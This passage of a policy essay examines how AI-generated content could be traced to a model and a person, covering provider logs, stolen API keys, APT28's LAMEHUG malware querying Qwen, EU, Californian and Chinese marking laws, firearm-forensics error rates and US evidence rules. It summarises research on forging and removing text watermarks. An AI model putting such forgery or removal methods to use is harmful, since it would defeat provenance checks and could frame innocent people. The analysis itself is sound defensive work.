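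An accurate log can also lead investigators to an innocent party. API customers identify themselves with a key, a secret code that also works for anyone who steals it. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. The account records would have shown the owners' names. Police have the same problem when a gun has been stolen from its last recorded buyer, although a gun owner is more likely to notice the theft than the owner of a key.

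One company's log may also cover only part of the work. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that more and more of the groups OpenAI bans seem to use several models, and OpenAI's 2026 report of the same name found that a Chinese influence operator did too. If one of those models runs on the user's own computer, nobody else has a log of that part.

### One open-weight model in four places

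The Chinese technology company Alibaba publishes the weights of the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Who has a record of its use depends on where someone runs it.

| Where the model runs | Who may have the prompts and outputs | Who may have account and payment records |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Alibaba | Alibaba |
| A third-party host | The host, or another company whose hardware it uses | The host |
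| A rented server | The renter, if the software saves them | The cloud company |
| A private machine | The owner, if the software saves them | Nobody, though a website may have a record of the download |

From the third row down, the conversation is not in any company's records. A company that rents out a server knows who paid, when the machine was running and which network addresses connected to it, but the renter runs the model and normally decides what to log. On a private machine, the remaining evidence is on the owner's disk, so police have to find and seize the computer to learn anything from it.

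A log may also be legally out of reach. Police outside China might find a record at Alibaba harder to obtain than one at a host in their own country. With closed models, investigators may also have to work out which company holds the log. When a business uses Anthropic's most capable models through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the retained prompts stay with Amazon or Google.

A 2025 cyberattack shows that a log can exist even when a model's weights are public. In July that year, CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) reported that attackers had emailed malware to Ukrainian government bodies. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency team, had moderate confidence that they were APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. The Hacker News (2025) quotes CERT-UA as saying that the malware, LAMEHUG, used the Qwen language model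 above through an API run by Hugging Face, the model-sharing company.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) confirms the model and the host, and attributes the attack to APT28 without CERT-UA's hedge. The attack was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The report doesn't discuss what Hugging Face logged. But Hugging Face requires a token, its version of an API key, and has to check it before answering a request, so it could presumably have known which tokens the attackers used and when. It could also have cut them off. Google similarly disabled the assets behind other malware that called its own Gemini model.

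The log would probably not have identified the attackers. Google thinks they used stolen tokens, which would mean the accounts belonged to other people. CERT-UA found that the emails came from a hijacked account and that the attackers controlled the malware through hijacked servers. Investigators following any of these leads would first reach a victim. The requests came from infected computers, so Hugging Face's records might have been more useful for finding other victims. If the attackers had run the model on their own server, Hugging Face would have had no record of the requests.

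### Identity checks, registered downloads and agent identifiers

Requiring cloud companies to verify their customers, as banks do, would extend logging by attaching a real name to the rented server in the table. It would work best against people who haven't prepared for it. One criminal group in Anthropic's report used automated tools to get through identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces, and stored the verified accounts for later. Google found advertisements on underground forums for fake images that could defeat bank-style checks. Anthropic says resellers run networks of fraudulent accounts across its API and other companies' clouds, including one network with more than 20,000 accounts.

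Supporters can reply that an identity check can be useful without stopping everyone, because a forged document or borrowed phone number is itself a lead, and reuse of either can link accounts. That seems right for ordinary fraud, but less so for state-backed groups. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, so a check that applied only to the largest customers would miss someone who rents one graphics processor for an afternoon. But checking every customer would mean collecting identity documents from many people who have done nothing wrong.

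Registering downloads would help less. Because the copies are identical, an investigator couldn't use a register to work out which of a popular model's many downloads produced a harmful text. The register might support a case against someone police already suspect, by showing that they had the model. But it would include researchers and hobbyists and miss anyone who got a copy from a friend.

Another proposal is to give identifiers to AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions for a user, such as browsing websites or sending emails. A website could record an agent's identifier, and police could take it to the company running the agent to specify the account, as OpenAI's policy requires. But an agent on a private machine could omit its identifier or copy another agent's. A digital signature would prevent simple copying, but somebody with a stolen API key could still act through its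 owner's account. Websites could refuse unidentified agents for risky actions such as payments. This would give the honest majority a reason to use identifiers, but it wouldn't stop a program that passes for a person using a web browser.

If an agent's identifier never changed, websites could also combine their records to follow one person's activity across the internet. The provider could issue a different identifier for each site and keep a list linking them. This would protect users from tracking by the websites but make the provider's records more sensitive.

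### Who should hold the conversations?

A store of prompts can contain medical questions, legal advice, company secrets and messages about other people who never agreed to have them stored, and a thief who broke in would get all of it at once. Anthropic reports that one group of hackers took more than a terabyte from a technology company, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers, and put it on a public website to force a ransom. A record like the Cambodian chats, which could help police find people trapped in a scam compound, could also help the compound's bosses find out who was planning to leave.

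The companies mainly protect users by keeping logs for a short time and restricting who can see them. Keeping conversations for a year instead of 30 days would expose about 12 times as many conversations in any one theft. But access rules protect people only as long as the company, or a court, leaves them in place. Critics of ATF's scanned sales records raise much the same objection to relying on a promise not to search them by name.

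Banks, hospitals and law firms had enough bargaining power to get a different arrangement. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* presented OpenAI and Anthropic as taking opposite approaches, but within weeks they were much closer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for misuse across many requests while the customer keeps the text, or at least the only keys to it. OpenAI's staff see the type and severity of a problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a plan under which businesses can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts and warnings go to their own security teams.

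These systems should still catch much misuse, including the use of stolen keys, and a company whose key has been stolen has good reason to show police its logs. The systems are less useful when the customer is the suspect, because police would have to ask the suspect for the evidence or get it from the cloud company, which may hold only an encrypted copy. The arrangements are also for organisations, so someone who asks a chatbot about a divorce on an ordinary consumer plan doesn't get them.

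A provider could still trace some outputs if it stored only a hash of each response, like the one in a C2PA manifest, and an account number instead of the conversation. Police who had a suspicious text could then ask whether its hash was on file, and nobody would need to read anyone's chats. This method would have found the Sputnik Africa post, which matched Claude's text exactly, but not the headlines in the same case that RIA Novosti, another Russian state outlet, ran with slight changes, because changing even one word changes the hash.

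## Do AI marking laws reach open-weight models?

The European Union, California and China have passed laws that require AI companies to mark AI-generated content. These laws mainly apply to companies that offer a working AI service to the public, so a developer that publishes only a model's weights usually has no duty to mark anything. California's law goes furthest, because from 2027 it is due to cover the websites where people download models.

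### Models and systems in EU law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides marking and labelling duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and offers it in the EU under its own name, whether free or for a fee. A deployer uses a system professionally. Providers must ensure that generated text, images, audio and video carry a machine-readable mark that lets others detect them as AI-made. Deployers must visibly label deep fakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility for it.

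The rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking output. Nobody has to mark content that was already public in August.

Whether the duty reaches open-weight models depends on the difference between a model and a system. A model is a set of trained weights, and a system is a working product, such as a chatbot, that combines a model with an interface and other software. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), Article 50 applies to systems and does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models.

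The AI Act exempts much open-source software, but not from Article 50, so a free, open-source image generator offered in the EU must still mark its pictures. Developers of open-source components, including models, have no such duty unless the component is itself a system. The Commission encourages these developers to build in marking where proportionate and feasible.

OpenAI, for example, must mark the pictures that ChatGPT makes for users in the EU, but it has no duty under Article 50 to mark what people generate with gpt-oss-120b on their own computers. A company that builds a writing assistant on gpt-oss-120b and sells it in the EU becomes the provider and has to mark the text.

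The EU could also reach developers of the largest models through their duty to reduce any "systemic risk" their models pose. The Commission notes in its guidelines that marking could form part of that work "where appropriate", but does not require it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### What the code of practice adds

The Act doesn't specify which marks to use. Six independent experts filled in the details in a voluntary code, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with Article 50, while others must show this some other way.

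*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out two layers of marking for images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs: digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC points out that only C2PA fits the description. Plain text needs only the watermark, and text under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, needs no marking, which would leave many fraudulent emails unmarked.

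Signatories may also keep fingerprints or logs of their output, but these can't replace the other layers. The code allows these logs to contain only output and creates no general duty to keep prompts. The first draft made logging mandatory "where necessary", according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

Each signatory must also offer a way to detect its marks. This can be a public specification, a program or an online service, and it normally has to be free. Police, journalists and independent researchers get unlimited free access. Because text watermarks are less reliable, a company may restrict text watermark detection to verified experts, including the police.

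Two of the requirements would especially help tracing. One lets users download a signed copy of a detection result, with the time of the test and a hash of the file, so an investigator could later show which file produced the result. The other requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. A company could do this by putting a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use, so nobody would have to try every company's detector.

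The code's robustness requirements cover changes to the content but not to the model, so an open-weight model's watermark could pass even if it vanishes after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Signatories must test whether their marks survive compression, cropping, paraphrasing, translation, and printing and scanning. They must also consider deliberate attempts to remove or copy the marks. Signatories must demonstrate "low error rates", but the code doesn't define a threshold.

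### How the duty on open weights disappeared

The first draft of the code, from December 2025, proposed that open-weight models carry marks encoded in their weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The second draft, in March 2026, eased the requirements on model providers, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers*. In the final code, model developers are only "encouraged" to add watermarks and to provide a detector before release.

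A developer who follows that advice might still not produce a lasting mark. Bontcheva and colleagues use "model watermarking" to mean a watermark added while the model generates its output, which may be the kind that users can switch off.

Two other provisions are lighter for open releases. Signatories must normally forbid users to strip the metadata, but under an open-source licence they need only describe keeping it as good practice in the documentation. They must also protect the private keys used to sign the metadata, except where this isn't possible, "for example in a local deployment scenario", and signatures made with unprotected keys are weak evidence.

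Dropping the first draft's proposal was defensible because few text watermarks in the weights survive fine-tuning well, so a strict requirement might have been impossible to meet. But the experts could have asked developers to include the best mark they had and publish how well it survived common changes. That would have caught some users who never modify the model and given developers a reason to improve their marks.

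### Who signed, and what happens to those who didn't

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, and 103 of them had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include several companies that release open weights: Meta, Mistral, Google, OpenAI and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list, nor are Hugging Face and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion.

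Signing the code doesn't guarantee that a company's open-weight models will mark their output. Meta can comply fully with the code in its own products and still publish a model that marks nothing. Article 50 still binds a company that hasn't signed whenever it offers a chatbot or image generator in the EU. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) warns that such companies may get more requests for information and may have to compare their measures with the code's.

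National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. The duty has covered older systems only since 2 December 2026, so it is too early to judge how strictly the authorities will apply it.

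### California's rule for download sites

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and amended it in October 2025 with AB 853. As amended, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 to developers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in California. It covers images, video and audio, but not text. Developers must put a hidden disclosure in the covered content their systems make and offer a free tool that detects it.

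AB 853 added duties for other companies that start on 1 January 2027. Large social platforms will have to tell users when a file has provenance data, and may not knowingly remove that data. If they comply, far more C2PA records should survive an upload than did in The Washington Post's tests.

Under the other new duty, sites that offer the source code or weights of generative AI systems for download may not knowingly offer a system that fails to place the disclosures the Act requires. California made a similar change to its gun laws when it replaced a microstamping rule for manufacturers with one for dealers.

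It is unclear what a download site would have to check, because a weights file doesn't normally add a disclosure on its own. If California accepts a download that comes with optional watermarking software, as Stable Diffusion's first release did, sites can comply easily but users can still produce unmarked pictures. If it requires watermarking built into the weights, sites might have to remove many of the image models they now offer. They would also have to test each fine-tuned version to learn whether the watermarking had survived, and the word "knowingly" may discourage them from doing so.

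The Act also requires a developer it covers to make anyone who licenses its system keep the disclosure working. If the developer learns that a licensee has disabled the disclosure, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This could work for a business customer but would do little about a public release, because the developer usually doesn't know who has the model, and revoking a licence doesn't delete downloaded copies.

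Federal action could still weaken or cancel California's law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

### China's rules for services, platforms and users

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require services that generate content for the public to add labels people can see or hear, and to identify the service in a hidden label in the file's metadata. The national standard behind the rules covers text, images, audio, video and virtual environments. It specifies details such as a label's size and how long it stays on screen, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025).

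Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find one. If a file has no hidden label but the platform detects other signs of AI, it must label the file as suspected AI content. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it.

These rules apply to services and don't require a developer to put a mark in published weights. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. Alibaba has to label Qwen's output when it runs the model as a public service in China, but someone who downloads Qwen and runs it privately gets no label from Alibaba.

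The duties on platforms and users still cover some output from private copies, because they apply when somebody posts the content, whichever model made it. But a fraudster will not declare a forged photograph, so the platform would have to detect it. Without a planted mark, the platform would have to rely on classifiers, which look for incidental traces and sometimes make mistakes.

### Four test cases

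The table shows who would have to make sure that the output carries a mark or label. The California column describes the law as it is due to stand from January 2027 and covers only images, video and audio.

| Case | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large developer releases new weights | Nobody, until someone builds a product on them | The download site, if it knows the disclosure is missing; possibly the developer | Nobody, until someone runs them as a public service |
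| A hobbyist uploads a fine-tuned model | Nobody, unless the upload is a working system | The download site, on the same condition | Nobody, until someone runs it as a public service |
| A foreign developer releases weights | Nobody, as for a European developer | The download site, on the same condition | Nobody, until someone runs them as a public service in China |
| Someone published the weights before the law | Nobody, though new products built on them must mark output | Apparently the download site, on the same condition | Nobody, though services that run them must label output |

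It is unclear whether California's law covers a large developer of open-weight models, because the law's threshold depends on monthly users. A developer can count how many times a model is downloaded, but not how many people use the copies.

The European Commission treats a company that retrains an existing system and offers it under its own name as the provider of a new system. The EU's definition of a provider also covers individuals and those who offer a system for free. A hobbyist who puts a fine-tuned image generator on a public website could therefore have to mark its pictures, but would not have to if they uploaded only the weights.

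Being outside the EU doesn't exempt the provider of a complete system if people in the EU use the system's output. But the Commission says that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" should not be enough on its own to bring a foreign provider under the law if it hasn't offered the system in the EU. If a foreign company makes a deep fake and posts it on the open internet, however, the Commission considers the company to have foreseen that people in the EU would see it.

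The EU's labelling rule for deployers applies even when they run the model on their own computers. An advertising agency that makes a deep fake this way must label it, just as if it had used ChatGPT. Someone acting in a purely personal capacity has no such duty, and one of the Commission's examples is a person who spreads deep fakes on social media. Other laws, such as those on fraud or defamation, still apply to that person. Article 50 does not require social platforms to label deep fakes or preserve their marks, although the Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve any existing marks.

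No law can add a mark to the copies people already have of a public model. California's rule could make an old model harder to find, since it applies to what a site offers now and appears to make no exception for older releases. Anyone who already has the file could keep using it or share it privately.

### Disclosing that AI made something, or identifying who used it

These laws mainly require companies to disclose that AI made something, and they don't require the mark to name the user. The EU code encourages signatories to include the name of the system, the company and the time, and to leave out privacy-sensitive information. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic, when announcing a text watermark to comply with the EU rules, said nobody can trace the mark to a person, organisation or chat. Such a mark is like a gun marking that shows the maker but has no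 serial number.

California's hidden disclosure comes closer to a serial number. It must include the developer's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier. The public detection tool must not reveal personal information, but the developer could use the identifier to find the matching entry in its logs, if it kept one. Police with a warrant might then be able to trace a picture to the account that made it.

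China goes further by requiring services to keep a record, for at least six months, of any user to whom they give content without a visible label. A service may provide such content if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it. Earlier Chinese rules, in force since January 2023, also require services that generate realistic synthetic media to verify their users' real identities. Together, these rules can connect an output to a named person if that person used a service that follows them.

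The EU has one requirement of this kind, for AI agents. The Commission's guidelines state that an agent dealing with people must disclose that it is an AI and also "the person on whose behalf they are acting". Knowing that person's name could help someone cheated by an agent. But the Act itself requires only the first disclosure, and the part of the guidelines on agents doesn't explain how anyone would check the name.

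### The case for and against marking open models

EU regulators justify marking mainly as a way to prevent deception. In the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that Europeans have "a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read. A mark can serve that purpose without being traceable to anyone. This helps explain why the code leaves logging optional, although a log would probably be more useful to an investigator than a second layer of marking.

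WITNESS fears that provenance records could expose anonymous film-makers, so rights groups like it have reason to prefer it that way. The code addresses part of this concern by requiring that any logging respect the protection of journalists' sources, and that a detection service delete submitted files as soon as it has tested them. Deletion lets a journalist check a leaked video without leaving a copy with the company, and it means that police can't later ask the company which files other people had tested.

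Developers of open models have less reason to watermark their models' output than companies that sell access to hosted ones. A hosted provider can turn on a watermark for all users and replace it when a better one appears, but an open-model developer has only one chance to add it, before release. The watermark may make the model's writing slightly worse for honest users and do little to stop dishonest ones from removing it. Users who dislike it can also choose another developer's unmarked model.

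People also raised the complaint about quality when Anthropic announced its watermark. According to Uuk, Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the code exempts them. Google's SynthID trial suggests that this answer is reasonable for hosted models, but it is less convincing for watermarks built into a model's weights, several of which made text less fluent.

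Developers also have a selfish reason to support marking, since marks would help them filter AI-generated content out of their training data. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) notes that models get worse when trained on such content. But each developer benefits mostly from other companies' marks, so this incentive alone is unlikely to persuade many developers to mark an open model.

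The EU's AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, so it could reconsider marks in open weights if they become more durable. Changing the code would affect only the companies that choose to sign it, because the code cannot add duties beyond those in the Act. Lawmakers would probably have to amend the Act to require marks from every developer that releases weights in the EU.

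## What would a match prove about who caused the harm?

Even if every AI output had a mark, a match would show only where the output probably came from. Proving who caused the harm takes further steps, and investigators can go wrong at each one. For guns, researchers have measured how often some of those steps fail.

### From the cartridge case to the gun

If police have a cartridge case and a suspect's pistol, an examiner test-fires the pistol and compares the test-fired cases with the police's case under a microscope. The examiner then reports an identification (same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive result. To measure accuracy, researchers run "black-box" studies, in which they give examiners cases whose origin the researchers know and record only the examiners' answers.

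The FBI's laboratory ran one of the largest, with 173 volunteers from other laboratories. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, deliberately made it hard, using guns and ammunition likely to produce confusing marks. In 2,835 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns, the examiners wrongly reported 26 identifications. They correctly eliminated 1,375 and called the other 1,434 inconclusive. The error rate depends heavily on how one counts that last group:

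| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Error rate, different guns | Error rate, same gun |
|---|---|---|
| Counted, but not as errors | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Left out | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Counted as errors | 51.5% | 25.6% |

*Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) notes that black-box studies almost always treat inconclusive answers as correct. *The Neglected Error* (2024) warns that this can make error rates artificially low, since an examiner could avoid mistakes by calling every difficult pair inconclusive. Counting all inconclusive answers as errors seems too harsh, because some marks are too poor to judge. But a court told only that the error rate is 0.9% won't learn that examiners failed to rule out the wrong gun about half the time.

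Two papers give different false-positive rates for the same earlier study because they treat inconclusive answers differently. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) gives 1.0%. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* gives 1 in 66, or 1.5%, the figure a council of presidential science advisers used in 2016. The higher figure leaves out inconclusive answers, which made up about a third of the results in comparisons between different guns.

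Guyll and colleagues also ran a test with 228 examiners and guns that had been in public circulation. The examiners made five false identifications in 900 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. They answered "inconclusive" in 36% of those comparisons, but in only 6% of comparisons of cases from the same gun. An inconclusive result is therefore some evidence in the suspect's favour, and Guyll and colleagues argue that prosecutors should disclose it to the defence.

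An average error rate is a poor guide to any one examiner's accuracy. In the FBI study, 137 of the 173 examiners made no mistakes with cartridge cases, while one wrongly matched 3 out of 11 pairs from different guns. The examiners also knew they were taking part in a study. The pairs had not been chosen by searching a database for the closest match among thousands of guns, and choosing them that way would probably make false identifications more common. NIST is reviewing the science behind these comparisons, but its *Firearm Examination* page still had no draft report in late November 2026. NIST says nobody can yet estimate reliable error rates for microstamps.

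Some courts have limited what examiners may tell a jury. In *United States v. Tibbs* (2019), a judge in Washington, DC, allowed an examiner to say only that the gun could not be excluded as the source. Maryland's highest court ruled 4–3 in *Abruquah v. State* (2023) that an examiner should not have testified without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun. The examiner could have said that the marks were consistent with that gun. Even with this more cautious wording, jurors still need to know how many other guns would leave consistent marks.

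### From the gun to the person who fired it

ATF can trace about four in five guns to a buyer, but the buyer is usually not the person police find with the gun. For guns traced to a buyer in 2022 and 2023, ATF reports that the buyer and the possessor were the same person in 12.8% of cases and different people in 55.8%. In the other 31.4%, the possessor was unknown. When the possessor was known, the buyer still had the gun about 19% of the time. As a share of all guns police submitted, including those ATF couldn't trace, the figure is about 10%.

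Prisoners' accounts also suggest that few offenders buy their guns directly from a dealer. *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes* (Alper and Glaze, 2019) reports a 2016 survey of US prisoners. Among those who had a gun during their offence, 43% got it on the street or the underground market, 25% got it from family or friends or as a gift, 7% found it at the scene, and 6% stole it. Only 7% bought it from a licensed dealer under their own name. Prisoners may not tell interviewers the truth, and the survey leaves out offenders whom police never caught. Many of these prisoners also never fired the gun.

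Guns often change hands because years pass between the sale and the crime. ATF puts the median time between the two at 2.9 years for guns traced in 2023. Its average for 2024 was 7.14 years, presumably because a minority of very old guns raises the average. The median for pistols was 2.3 years in 2022 and 2023, compared with 8.8 for revolvers.

A successful trace can lead police to the shooter. It can also lead them to a buyer who supplied the gun illegally or who knows who has it. ATF treats a gun's recovery within three years of sale as a possible sign of trafficking.

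### From an AI output to a person

To trace an AI output to a person, investigators have to connect the output to a model, the model to an account or a particular copy, and the account or copy to a person. Suppose they are 95% sure of the model, 90% sure of the account if they have the right model, and 80% sure of the person if they have the right account. The chance that all three links are right is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68%. A better watermark detector could raise that to 72% at most, because it would improve only the first link.

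A usage log can make the second step much stronger. If a provider's log contains the exact text of a long fraudulent email, created minutes before somebody sent it, the logged account almost certainly produced it and the watermark hardly matters. A private copy leaves no such log with a provider, and a watermark shared by every download can't show which copy produced the text.

The third step, from the account holder to the person responsible, resembles the step from a gun's buyer to the shooter. Hackers use stolen API keys and hijacked accounts, and colleagues or relatives may share a login. There is no AI equivalent of ATF's 12.8% figure. OpenAI and Anthropic publish how many requests for user data they receive, but those counts don't show how often the account holder was responsible.

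Tracing a text to the person who generated it with AI also doesn't prove who used it to cause harm. Shootings usually don't raise this problem because firing the gun causes the injury, whereas a text harms nobody until somebody uses it. For example, a company might ask a chatbot for a sample scam email to train its staff, and a criminal might copy it from the training website. With a perfect log, investigators could identify the company, but they would still need to show who sent the email to the victim.

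### Forged marks

Researchers usually measure watermark detection rates on the assumption that nobody is trying to incriminate someone else. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev tested whether an attacker without the secret key could make other text pass as watermarked. They succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, for under $50, and forged some watermarks that researchers had previously considered safe.

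Marks that always favour the same tokens are especially vulnerable, because an outsider can work out which tokens they favour. Bakshi and colleagues criticise the fixed-preference scheme by Christ and colleagues for this, and their own method, OpenStamp, varies the favoured tokens with the context to make the pattern harder to learn.

A mark can also spread without any intent to deceive. When te Lintelo and colleagues trained another model to imitate their marked one, that model picked up the mark. This helps an owner show that somebody copied a model, but it could also lead an investigator to attribute a text to a model that never produced it.

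Researchers have proposed several defences against watermark forgery. In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2025), Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues found that the forgery methods they studied left statistical irregularities that their tests could reliably detect. A new forgery method might not leave the same traces. In *Publicly Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023), Fairoze, Garg and colleagues embed a digital signature in the text that nobody can create without a private key. This suits a hosted model, but if an open-weight model could sign its output unaided, anyone who downloaded it could sign too.

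Anyone with a marked open-weight model can also produce as much genuinely marked text as they like, so the mark can't show that the developer had anything to do with a text. If each recipient had a different mark, somebody who stole one copy could incriminate its rightful owner without forging anything. Microstamping has a similar weakness, since a criminal could collect someone else's spent cartridge cases at a shooting range and drop them at a crime scene, where the genuine microstamps would lead police to the wrong person.

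Making watermarks harder to remove can make this worse. If a mark survives heavy editing, it will still be there after somebody turns a harmless answer into a threat. A detector may then correctly identify the model as the source of most of the words, even though a person added the harmful part.

### How many alarms would be right?

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 texts carries a watermark, and that a detector finds 99% of watermarked texts with a 1% false-positive rate. Among 100,000 texts, 100 are watermarked and the detector finds 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 texts without a watermark. Only 99 of the 1,098 texts it flags, or about 9%, are watermarked.

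The table shows the effect of a stricter threshold, assuming that the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width:

| False-positive rate | Marked texts found, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 94 | 100 | 49% | 940 |
| 0.01% | 82 | 10 | 89% | 8,200 |
| 0.0001% | 46 | 0.1 | 99.8% | 460,000 |

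The last column measures the strength of the evidence separately from how rare marked texts are. The likelihood ratio is:

LR = P(evidence if the text is marked) / P(evidence if it is not)

At the first threshold, this is 99% divided by 1%, or 99. To find out how convinced an investigator should be, multiply it by the odds before the test:

odds after the test = odds before the test × LR

If 1 text in 1,000 is marked, the odds start at 1 to 999. Multiplying by 99 gives about 1 to 10, the same 9% as before. If other evidence had already suggested a one-in-ten chance that this text was marked, the same alarm would raise that chance to about 92%.

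Firearm comparisons work the same way. In the FBI study, examiners reported an identification in 74.4% of comparisons of cartridge cases from the same gun and 0.92% of those from different guns, so the likelihood ratio of an identification is about 81. If there was a 50% chance beforehand that the suspect's gun fired the cartridge, an identification raises it to about 99%. If the suspect's gun was one of 1,000 equally likely guns, the chance rises to 7.5%. Guyll and colleagues describe even odds as the starting point of an unbiased juror. That seems too high when police found the gun only by searching a large database, because they may have no other reason to suspect it.

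An expert should also report the score itself, because both weak and strong results can trigger an alarm. In the bell-curve example, a text that barely passes the 1% threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so its score is no evidence either way. A typical marked text has a ratio of about 50,000. The figure of 99 is for all alarms together and could badly mislead a jury about either text.

Forgery limits how strong the evidence can be. If 1 in 1,000 texts without a genuine mark had a forged one (an invented figure), the likelihood ratio could never exceed 1,000 for a detector that can't recognise forgeries. A stricter threshold wouldn't raise this limit, because a good forgery would pass it too.

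### When the false-positive rate is unknown

The calculation needs a false-positive rate that applies to the text in question. Among detectors for open-weight models, green-list detectors and GaussMark can supply one no matter who wrote the text, but OpenStamp can't. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that OpenStamp's score "does not constitute a formal statistical test", so the 1% false-positive rate in their results may not hold for other kinds of text.

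The OpenStamp score could easily confuse a jury because it is a kind of likelihood ratio that compares the marked model only with the unmarked original. The developer keeps the original private, so a defendant is unlikely to claim that it wrote the text and more likely to say that a person or another company's model did. To test that claim, an expert would have to run the detector on many similar texts written by people and by other companies' models.

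### Rules for machine-generated evidence

In US federal courts, a watermark expert's testimony would have to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the rule on expert testimony. The side calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method that was reliably applied. Under the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision, judges also ordinarily consider the method's known or potential error rate.

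The rules are less clear if nobody calls an expert. A party can offer a computer's output with a certificate under Rule 902(13), or through a technician who ran the software but doesn't know how it works. The certificate shows that the output is authentic, meaning it came from that system, but the output can still be wrong. Rule 901(b)(9) calls for evidence that a process "produces an accurate result", but the standard is low. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reports that a memo to the federal rules committee said this provision confuses authenticity with reliability, but warned that abolishing it could affect simpler machine evidence.

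The committee has drafted a new Rule 707 to close the gap. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the version revised in May. AI output offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's reliability tests if it would count as expert opinion coming from a person. The party offering it would ordinarily still have to provide an expert to explain the system. In exceptional cases, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies showing a low error rate.

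The revised draft might not cover every tracing tool. The first version covered "machine-generated" evidence, while the new one covers AI, which it defines as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions". A classifier that guesses which model wrote a text seems to fit. A program that counts green tokens does simple arithmetic, so lawyers could argue about whether it meets the definition.

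Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether developers tested the system in conditions like those of the case, and whether independent evaluators and the other side have access to it. Access could be a problem for secret watermark detectors. If OpenStamp's developer runs the test privately and reports a match, the defence can't check the result. If the developer hands over the original weights, a leak would expose the watermark. A court could let a defence expert examine the system under a confidentiality order, which would reduce that risk but not remove it.

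A second draft, Rule 901(c), deals with deepfakes offered as genuine evidence. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated a recording would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic. A watermark match could help the challenger meet the first requirement, even if nobody knew who had made the recording.

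Neither draft is close to becoming law. The committee held both back in May for more study, partly because judges have seen few deepfake disputes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced one, though that count can't include fakes that nobody challenged. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years. The committee planned an October symposium on whether either rule was needed. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

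### Using a match as a lead

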